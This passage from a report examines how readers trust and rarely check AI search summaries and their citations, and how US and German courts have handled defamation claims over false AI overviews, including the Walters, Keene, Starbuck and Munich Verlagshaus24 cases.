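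Most of the lost clicks were probably not attempts to check anything. But in 72% of searches with an overview, the reader opened no outside page from the results, and so had no chance to see there that a source said something else. Participants were about equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw overviews, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since readers who don't notice a false answer have no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

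Readers rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI overviews. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed 91,121 visits to Google search pages by a panel of 900 American adults in March 2025. Panelists clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The study was observational, but this difference persisted after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query.

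The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues reran the searches in April to see which ones produced overviews, and some citations had probably changed by then. They also counted only the first three links in each overview. Even if the true figure were several times higher, nearly all readers would still leave without opening a cited page.

People also skipped links before overviews existed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites the research firm SparkToro's estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026, counting those with and without overviews, ended without a click to a website. But an ordinary search result usually shows an extract from the page, so someone who doesn't click has still seen some of the publisher's own words, which an overview replaces with new sentences.

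### What people do when they check

People say they are more careful than the browsing records suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, most of whom said they verified answers at least some of the time. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) surveyed 2,000 British adults and found a gap even within people's own answers. When asked for quick reactions, 64% agreed that it was important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38% said they would question the information in an AI summary.

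People may not open links even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI assistants, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, but their click rate was only about 12%. The students' satisfaction with most of the assistants still averaged above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small for the exact rates to be reliable.

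By contrast, 87% of participants in another experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), used at least one of the fact-checking tools provided. People probably check more, however, when researchers put the tools in front of them. Some participants also checked badly, by asking the same chatbot again or stopping at the first source that agreed with it.

A careful reader can also check whether a claim is true without checking whether the cited source made it. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described searching Google for reputable sources that "echo what AI is saying". Such a search may also bring up an AI overview. Another respondent objected that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI", which fairly describes the problem with relying on readers to catch errors.

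### Trust in links that nobody opens

If readers seldom open links, a false citation might reassure them as much as a real one. Two experiments tested this and disagreed.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a Google search had found for the answer, and others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

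The number of citations had only a small effect on ratings, explaining less than 1% of the variation (calculated from the published test statistic). Each person gave ten ratings, but the test treated all of the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%, and "checking" only meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address.

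Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used a much larger, representative sample of 4,927 American adults. They showed participants real AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccine schedules, with or without links. Links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken, invalid or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones.

The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of bad link. Ding and colleagues took random links from other people's questions, so a link about football might appear under an answer about tax, and readers could become suspicious at a glance. Li and Aral's invalid links may have looked more plausible. Real misattributions are often plausible too. For example, a link to the Ferrow Courier looks right beside a sentence about a man in Ferrow. Li and Aral's result is therefore the better guide to real misattributions,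 although both experiments measured trust in the answer, not whether readers believed the named source had made the claim.

### Opinions and purchases

Trust ratings don't show whether a summary changes what people think about its subject. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether summaries have this effect, using 2,004 Americans and mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. All pages on a topic showed the same balanced mix of results. Most participants also saw an AI summary that described only the benefits or only the harms, drawn entirely from those results.

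Compared with the page without a summary, summaries of the benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable on a six-point scale, and summaries of the harms made them 0.40 points less favorable. These effects are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they came from reading about 100 words once. The harm summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. The benefit summaries had no clear effect on either, though the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

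The summaries in this experiment were one-sided but did not invent anything, so the findings concern selective emphasis more than false attribution. Participants also couldn't click on the results. They answered the questions right after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

A summary can also change the opinion it attributes to someone. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarize product reviews and news interviews, then used software to label each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in about 26.5% of cases. In an experiment with 70 people, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read summaries of reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

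The gap was 32 percentage points, which the university and the paper both describe as "32% more likely". In relative terms, the summaries' readers were about 60% more likely to say they would buy. Neither number applies to ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose examples in which the tone had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive.

Such reversals were rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), four models turned a negative review into a positive summary only 1.4% to 2.2% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The purchase experiment is therefore evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but not that summaries usually make people buy more.

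### Warnings and corrections

Google and Apple warn readers that any summary might be wrong. Whatever its value as a legal defense, such a warning helps readers only if it makes them doubt false statements more than true ones.

Li and Aral's experiment suggests that general signals can lower readers' trust without helping them spot false sentences. People trusted identical information less when they were told that AI had produced it. Colored highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each part also lowered trust, whether the confidence was high or low.

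Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels, percentages and source labels on 5,151 people, using answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The labels slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. The researchers also interviewed eight users, some of whom were confused about what the labels meant. One thought a confidence percentage measured how closely the answer matched its source, and another assumed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked the answer.

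BBC and Ipsos tested a more specific warning. All 2,000 people in their survey saw a real AI news summary that contained an error, and half also saw a note saying that journalists had checked it and found that type of error. Among those who saw the note, the share who instinctively disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" was 11 percentage points higher. In workshops with 36 other people, some said they would be more careful in future but went back to skimming when a later summary looked clean and named familiar outlets.

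These experiments measured people's opinion of an answer or of AI in general. They did not test whether someone who had believed a false accusation would stop believing it after a correction, or would still feel uneasy about the accused a month later. Corrections in real life also arrive late, if at all. When Google fixes an overview, only people who search again see the new version.

### Blame for the source and harm to the person

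The BBC's survey also asked who was responsible for errors in AI summaries. Respondents most often held AI companies and regulators responsible, but many also blamed the news outlet named in the summary.

| Question | AI companies or technology | Government or regulators | News providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should ensure that AI answers are accurate? | 36% | 31% | 23% |
| Who is to blame for an error? | 20% for the technology, 18% for its providers | Not given | 13% |

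A larger share, 35%, instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because people can agree with that statement and still think the AI company is mainly at fault. Workshop participants tended to blame the AI for a slip such as a wrong date, but they put more of the blame on the named source when an error changed the meaning of a story. One woman who saw a faulty summary citing the BBC asked, "what's the BBC doing involved in this?"

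The BBC has a stake in this result too, and people's answers about blame may not predict whether they stop reading an outlet. The basic finding is still plausible, because a reader who sees a publisher's name beside a false statement can't easily tell whether the error came from the publisher or the summary.

A false attribution can harm both the source and the person described, often among different readers. In the Ferrow example, readers who believe that Colin Marsh the dentist overcharged patients may avoid him, but they have no reason to think less of the Courier, which the overview cited. Readers who learn that the claim is false may stop blaming Marsh and decide that the Courier prints lies. A correction that says only "Marsh did not overcharge anyone" would help Marsh but harm the Courier. To protect both, it would also have to say that the Courier never reported that he had.

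None of these experiments tested a damaging claim about a named private person. Xu, Dash and colleagues found that people who knew less about a health issue were more easily swayed by a summary of its benefits. If the same is true of accusations, people who don't know Marsh would be especially likely to believe one. But an accusation of fraud is more surprising than a claim about sweeteners, so it might prompt more people to open the link. Organizers did act on at least one false overview, cancelling a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac.

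Readers also have more reason to check when they have more to lose. Some respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* said they looked at the links when a task was consequential. Someone choosing a dentist loses almost nothing by skipping Marsh and calling the next name on the list, even if Marsh could lose his practice over the accusation.

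## When is a company liable in the United States for a false summary about someone?

People who sue over a false AI summary have to prove much the same things as people who sue a newspaper. Feiner reported in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* that, as of November 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, and none seems to have done so since. OpenAI won the best-known early case, but judges have since let two lawsuits against Google continue.

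### What the plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. The rules vary by state. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law. The table applies them to the imaginary overview that told someone to "be careful" because Colin Marsh, the Ferrow dentist, had overcharged patients.

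| Element | In Marsh's case |
|---|---|
| The statement is defamatory | People think less of a dentist who overcharges |
| A third party received it, which lawyers call publication | The person looking for a dentist read it |
| It refers to the plaintiff | The overview gives Marsh's name, profession and town |
| The third party would understand that it is defamatory | The words "be careful" leave little doubt |
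| It caused injury | Marsh lost patients, for example |

Delaware doesn't require proof of a specific financial loss for some kinds of accusation, which lawyers call defamation per se. These traditionally include claims that someone is dishonest in their profession.

Crediting a false accusation to someone else is not normally a defense. If a newspaper prints "A rival says Marsh cheats his patients", it can be as liable as the rival, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. Adding "according to Wikipedia" would therefore not excuse the newspaper, even if Wikipedia did contain the accusation.

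A false attribution can also defame the source. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that he said a journalist had made up. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words is a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters their meaning. By that standard, Sharon Graham would probably have no case over "drastic pay reductions", since she had complained of "savage pay cuts". A publisher wrongly named as the source of a claim would have to show that the claim hurt its reputation, which is easier with a false crime story than with a wrong concert time.

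### Public figures and private people

The plaintiff also has to show that the defendant was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials to prove actual malice, and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. Carelessness is not enough, and the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence.

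Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may let private people win by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, rather than actual malice. Limited public figures have to prove actual malice only for statements about the controversy that made them known. Marsh the dentist would almost certainly count as a private person, while Ruth Adeyemi, as the town engineer, might count as a public official.

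Some lawyers and politicians want to abolish the actual malice rule. Masnick and Dark Helmet, in *actual malice*, describe the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN as an attempt to overturn it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in mid-2026, so the rule still applies to the AI cases.

### Why large groups usually can't sue

Lawsuits over statements about a group usually fail because the statement has to refer to the plaintiff. If the statement "Ferrow's residents cheat on their taxes" appears in an overview, an individual resident can't easily show that readers took it to be about them in particular. The result may be different if the group is small or the context points to one member.

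There is no fixed limit on how large a group can be for its members to sue over a statement about the group. *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952) concerned a book that made sexual allegations about the staff of a Dallas department store. The court allowed claims by 15 of the store's 25 salesmen but dismissed claims by 30 of its 382 saleswomen. A company or association can sue in its own name if a statement damages its reputation.

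A defamation claim over a false summary of a public consultation would usually also fail because the summary would not damage anyone's reputation. "Residents want the bridge closed to cars" may misrepresent nearly everyone in Ferrow, but wanting a bridge closed is not disgraceful.

### Whose words are in an AI overview?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects websites and their users from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a forum user falsely accuses Marsh of overcharging, Marsh can sue that user but generally can't sue the forum for hosting the post or Google for linking to it. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have mostly held that this protection remains even after the victim tells the website about the falsehood.

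Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for its own words. The law treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information. Courts often ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the statement unlawful.

AI companies can argue that a summary only condenses other people's pages, like the extract a search engine shows below a link. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued over a Google search result that placed his name next to the words "indecency with a child". The source listed two unrelated court cases one after the other, and Google's extract ran them together. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because its automatic editing had not materially contributed to the alleged defamation.

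An AI overview contains new sentences written by the model, not just excerpts of existing text. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but his remark was not a ruling. Liability could also depend on the kind of error.

| What the overview does | Example | Where the damaging part came from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its source accurately | "A forum user heard that Marsh overcharged" | The forum user |
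| Escalates the claim | "Marsh defrauded his customers" | The user made the complaint, and the model turned it into fraud |
| Misassigns the claim | "Marsh the dentist overcharged" | The user made the complaint, and the model applied it to the dentist |
| Inserts a claim | "The state is suing Marsh" | The model |

The argument for immunity is strongest in the first row and weakest in the last. It would be odd to treat a claim as someone else's information if nobody else had made it. ASIS International (2026) reported that a Munich court rejected Google's comparable argument that the content of an overview was not Google's own.

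None of the three arguments in Google's motion to dismiss the Starbuck case relied on Section 230, so Adams did not have to decide whether it applied. Google also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarize the Second Amendment Foundation's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that Walters was not a party to the case and that the filing did not mention him.

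Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three grounds for the ruling, each enough to end the case.

She first found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he had accepted terms that warned about errors. In this exchange, ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't provide what he wanted. The finding is fairly narrow because it depends on what Riehl knew. Someone using ChatGPT for the first time might reasonably have believed the answer.

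Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters counted as a public figure, partly because his large radio audience gave him a way to answer false claims. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent facts. But he had no evidence that anyone at the company had reason to expect this particular answer to be false. Cason also found no negligence.

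The negligence finding could matter more to private people than the rest of the ruling. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm in the case, says OpenAI was not negligent because it leads the industry in reducing invented answers and takes great care to warn users. If other courts accept that reasoning, a private person could lose whenever the company had been at least as careful as its competitors, however damaging the statement was. Other courts might reject it, because Walters never rebutted OpenAI's expert testimony, so Cason heard only one side of the technical evidence.

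The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl had checked ChatGPT's claim and found it was false.

### Wolf River v. Google

LTL LED, a Minnesota solar company that does business as Wolf River Electric, alleges that Google's AI Overviews stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Four of its officers are also plaintiffs because some overviews named them. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, the company says that Google cited numerous sources but that none reported such a lawsuit. If that is true, the overviews inserted the claim, and the links made it look like established news.

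Wolf River has much more specific evidence of harm than Walters had. It alleges that one customer cancelled a $39,680 contract on March 3, 2025, and mentioned lawsuits that appeared when he "Googled" the company. The next day another customer, who had received a $26,400 proposal, allegedly refused to do business because of the attorney general's supposed lawsuit. Google could still dispute whether these customers read an overview or something else in the search results.

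Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and the case then moved to federal court. In July 2025, Wolf River asked for the case to return to state court, and that request was still undecided when Haynes Boone described the case. There seems to be no reported ruling on whether the overviews were defamatory.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He then agreed to gather evidence in prison for the FBI against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. Hall was convicted, Keene's conviction was expunged, and Keene's memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

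Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) lists four overviews that Keene says appeared in May and June 2025:

- One said he was serving life without parole for "multiple convictions".
- Another said he was serving life without parole for murdering three women.
- A third said he had been convicted of drug trafficking.
- The last said he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina.

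The first three overviews appeared in response to the search "Jimmy Keene net worth". All four cited a Wikipedia page that, according to Keene, did not contain the false statements. Google may have confused him with Hall, since many accounts of the case mention both men. Keene says relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the first two overviews.

On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let Keene's claims over the first, second and fourth overviews continue. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so Durkin did not find that Google had defamed Keene. The drug trafficking claim, which did not go forward, was the closest to Keene's real history.

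Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the complaint adds four overviews from June to September 2026. One allegedly repeated the claim about a life sentence in Butner. The others allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and said he had been sentenced for a conspiracy involving weapons. Keene says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge.

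The complaint gives two figures for damages, at least $2.5 million on its first page and "$250.000.000", with periods instead of commas, further on. As of mid-October, the court record showed no response from Google. Bot Mutiny also reports that the case treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice.

### Starbuck's lawsuits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, first sued Meta in 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The two sides settled that August (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*), so no court ruled on whether Meta was liable.

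Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products made between August 14 and October 17 of that year. These included accusations that he had raped a minor, shot a man in the leg, and stalked an ex-wife who does not exist. He says Google's AI invented both the claims and their sources. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

In his defamation suit against Google, the conservative activist Starbuck uses statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, as evidence that Google knew about the problem. He is not seeking damages for those statements, which allegedly linked him to a white supremacist in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) nevertheless describes the case as one about Bard.

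Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026, under an even more lenient test than the one Durkin's federal court uses. Delaware courts let a case continue if it is reasonably conceivable that the plaintiff could win, while federal courts require the claim to be plausible.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown damages, which it said Tennessee law requires. Starbuck lives in Tennessee, and the two sides disagreed over which state's law applied. Adams answered that emotional distress can be enough in Tennessee. Starbuck had said that he feared someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family, and that the FBI was investigating death threats against him.

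### Warnings and links

Google says its AI products carry warnings about mistakes, so reasonable readers would not take their answers as fact. It repeated this argument about its AI overviews in a January 2026 brief in the Keene case, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026).

Neither judge has decided whether the warnings protect Google. The complaints didn't mention them, and Keene says his lawyer ran test searches that showed no warnings. Google can raise the defense again once there is evidence of who saw a warning, where it appeared and what it said. Similar evidence helped OpenAI defeat Walters's lawsuit.

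Durkin nevertheless gave a reason Google may find this harder than OpenAI did. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had already seen it make things up. Someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact and may not think of the answer as AI-generated. Durkin also quoted Google's description of search, in which the company promises "relevant and reliable information".

He was also unconvinced that a link to an accurate Wikipedia page cures a false sentence beside it. Readers would notice the contradiction only if they opened the page, and the citation makes that seem unnecessary. In the browsing data, readers rarely open a cited page, which supports his view. On this reasoning, a false attribution makes the company's position worse because it gives readers a reason to believe the claim.

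AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the Walters ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. That openness is useful, but the ruling could also encourage companies to rely on a vague warning instead of fixing a known error. Few people would accept a front-page notice that a newspaper "may include mistakes" as a defense for everything it printed.

### Who saw the statement, and what they asked

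A statement is not legally published if only the plaintiff has seen it. Publication is especially hard to prove for AI answers, because the wording can differ each time and a screenshot shows only what one person saw. Google told the Delaware court that Starbuck had not named anyone who was misled.

Starbuck said that his children and colleagues had received false statements, and that two strangers had asked him about accusations they got from Google's AI. He also said that the AI had generated a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams relied heavily on that number to infer that other people had received the 22 statements, because she could not rule out that it was correct.

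The chatbot's number is very weak evidence. A language model can produce a precise figure without looking anything up, and nothing in the ruling shows that the chatbot had access to usage records. Eugene Volokh, a law professor writing for Reason (2025), called the chatbot's supposed admissions red herrings. The two strangers are better evidence, but Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that Google would have to learn their names and question them under oath. Adams also noted that Starbuck might have trouble proving publication later.

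Delaware doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that the reader would have understood it as defamatory. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes a broader argument OpenAI made earlier, that ChatGPT is a "private drafting tool" and so publishes nothing when it answers a user. That argument did not persuade the Georgia court to dismiss the case at the outset.

Google also says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce the accusations. If he typed the prompts himself and nobody else saw the answers, there was no publication. Adams refused to assume this had happened, but a record of the prompts could support Google later.

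The argument is much weaker when a stranger asks an ordinary question. "Jimmy Keene net worth" isn't a question about murder. A cautious patient might type the more leading "Colin Marsh Ferrow scam", but that wouldn't mean Marsh had caused the false answer. Volokh similarly distinguishes people whom an answer might deceive from people who already know about the errors and are investigating them.

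### Whose state of mind counts

According to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*, Google has argued that the actual malice standard can't apply to software because software has no beliefs about whether a sentence is true. If courts fully accepted this argument, a company could automate its publishing and never be liable to a public figure for defamation.

Existing law only partly settles when a company is liable. When the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff has to prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. A suit over a Gemini summary therefore depends on what Google's employees knew. Walters failed this test because knowing that a chatbot sometimes invents things is different from knowing that it will say something false about a particular person.

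A complaint to the company can provide that more specific knowledge. Starbuck says Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams held that the letters might help prove malice if they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, and those people could have acted but did not. She had not seen the letters, so she did not know which statements they mentioned. Volokh also thinks continuing to publish a statement after learning it was false might be enough.

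The timing of complaints is less favorable to an AI company than to a newspaper. The test is what a publisher knew when it published, and a newspaper usually hears from the victim after the story is out. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that the Times's failure to retract an advertisement was not adequate evidence of malice. But an AI system writes a new answer each time someone asks, so a complaint about one answer can reach the company before the system repeats the false claim in another.

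Google's best reply may be that each answer is different, so an employee who learns that one accusation is false doesn't necessarily know that the model will produce another. Keene says in his amended complaint that he complained three times in 2025, and that Google apologized each time and blamed an AI error. If an overview did repeat the claim about a life sentence in Butner a year later, he can argue that Google already knew it was false. His complaints about that claim would be much weaker evidence that Google knew an overview would call him a gun dealer.

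Google might also show that it tried to fix the problem and failed. That would look more like carelessness than malice, which could defeat a claim by Keene or Starbuck but not necessarily one by a private person. If Marsh reported the false overview and Google did nothing, he could argue that the company was negligent without proving what any employee believed. But he would first have to learn that the overview existed, and a patient who chose another dentist because of it would have had no reason to tell him.

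## How have courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere treated false AI summaries?

German courts can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop making an unlawful statement, whether or not the company was at fault. If Colin Marsh practiced dentistry in Germany and only wanted the false overview stopped, he would not have to prove that Google had been careless or what its employees believed. The victim gets no money from an injunction, but breaking one can be expensive for the company. Google has lost at least two of these cases since May 2026 and won one about trademarks.

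### A scam search that Google suggested

The most detailed ruling is LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich Regional Court from May 28, 2026. The plaintiffs were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". Google didn't dispute that this happened.

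On January 20, 2026, that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the company lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, withheld digital content they had paid for, and kept changing its name to be harder to trace. It also included advice not to pay unjustified demands. A second overview, six days later, added a claim about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

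Both overviews connected the publishers with other companies. The publishers said in a sworn statement that they had no such connection, and Google offered nothing specific to rebut it. The first source listed beside each overview was a law firm's article that warned about a different company and never mentioned the publishers. Google's system had apparently merged businesses with similar names, much as the Ferrow overview merged two people named Colin Marsh.

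The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews distinguished between the businesses and included a warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious one.

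### Whose statement it was

German law distinguishes between someone who causes an infringement directly and someone who only contributes to another person's. Courts have normally treated search engines as contributors. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act on a linked page only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich court, however, treated Google as a direct infringer.

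One reason was that the overviews, unlike a list of links, answered "yes", sorted accusations under headings and gave advice. Google's system had evaluated the search results, then reworded and reordered them, and only Google controlled that system.

The court gave more weight to the other reason, that the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or accused the publishers of switching between those names. In this report's terms, the overviews inserted the connection and so assigned another company's conduct to the publishers.

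Some of the accusations had a basis in customer reviews and forum posts that Google submitted, which contained complaints about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name. The court replied that anonymous reviews don't prove an accusation true, and that Google had made the accusations its own by rewording them. Because the accusations damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and it couldn't.

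This part of the ruling also applies to claims that sources did make. Suppose three reviewers write that a shop never answers its phone, and an overview states as fact that nobody can reach the shop by phone. Under the Munich court's reasoning, Google would have to prove that this is true. The court did not decide what would happen if the overview attributed the claim correctly, as in "three reviewers complained that nobody answered the phone".

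The court treated the central accusation, that the shop was known for dubious practices, as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but the court gave this one little protection because it rested on the false connection. The court also reasoned that an opinion generated by an algorithm doesn't express anyone's conviction, so Google's interest in it was mainly commercial.

### Why the usual protections did not apply

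The Federal Court of Justice had exempted search engines from checking pages in advance because people need search engines to use the web, and because a search company can't easily investigate what strangers have written. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI overviews, since the search links already make the web usable and Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone.

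Google also cited a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, in which the Federal Court of Justice had limited a search company's duties to suggestions it had received complaints about. The Munich court replied that an autocomplete suggestion is part of a question, whereas an overview is an answer.

The judges also worried that the publishers would have no one to sue. The publishers had no claim against the law firm, which had never accused them of anything. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some work to check.

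The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation, protects hosting companies from liability for material their users supply, if they don't know it is illegal and act promptly once they do. The court held that Google couldn't rely on this protection because it did more than host other people's material. It also pointed out that the Act leaves national courts free to order a company to end an infringement. Even a company that only hosts material can therefore face an injunction, so the protection probably matters more when a victim wants damages.

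The court left open whether Google has to check an overview only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. The ruling is therefore much less clear about companies that have never received a complaint than about those that ignore one. The court did reject the idea that Google could limit itself to obvious violations.

### Checking the links and deleting the text

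At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked pages. The court compared overviews to newspaper front pages. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. An overview also makes sense on its own, and the court found nothing in these texts to suggest that they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

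In the Keene case in Chicago, Judge Durkin made a similar point about links. Google could respond to the Munich ruling with a more prominent warning, but this might not be enough, because the court also held that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the speaker.

Lastly, Google argued that its system had changed and no longer produced the disputed texts. Under German law, a company usually has to promise to pay a penalty for any repetition before a court will accept that the risk has passed. Google had made no such promise, and the judges thought its algorithms might produce the same claims again. The fact that overviews are constantly rewritten counted against Google in Munich, though it may help the company in the United States.

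### What the publishers did not win

The court banned eight of the ten statements the publishing house had challenged and seven of the nine its subsidiary had challenged. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, which the court did not limit to Germany. Google also has to pay 80% of the court costs.

One refused claim concerned a debt collection agency that the publishers supposedly worked with. The court didn't consider the allegation damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't addressed it in their sworn statement.

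The judges also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, saying that neither overview contained it. This is puzzling because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with a warning to be extremely careful with Verlagshaus24 because of a known scheme that does exactly those things. The court may have taken the warning to be about the scheme and not the publishers, but it didn't explain this. PPC Land repeated that the claim appears in neither overview.

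The order is interim, and judges in such proceedings decide quickly on documents and sworn statements, without a full trial. Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### The Berlin perfume case

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court described the same feature in nearly opposite terms. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise cheaper imitations of its branded perfumes. Google's overviews and AI Mode answers had listed these "scent twins" with links to the sellers.

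The court rejected the claim. A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the judges thought ordinary users would see an overview as a new format for search results and would not connect Google's search service with the perfumes. The judges added that Google didn't present the texts as its own or steer their content. A claim under competition law also failed, because a search engine and a perfume seller don't compete and Google had no stake in the imitators' sales.

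The two rulings are compatible because the courts answered different legal questions. A newspaper that names a perfume in an article makes its own statement but doesn't advertise the perfume. The facts also differed. *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SKW Schwarz, notes that the Berlin texts largely kept to what the ordinary search results contained, while the Munich overviews added accusations. The perfume company had also told the court that its case was not about a failure to act after a complaint.

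The Munich and Berlin rulings are harder to reconcile in their reasoning than in their results. The Munich judges held Google responsible because it alone controlled the algorithms. The Berlin judges thought Google had no decisive influence, because the content depended on what other people had published.

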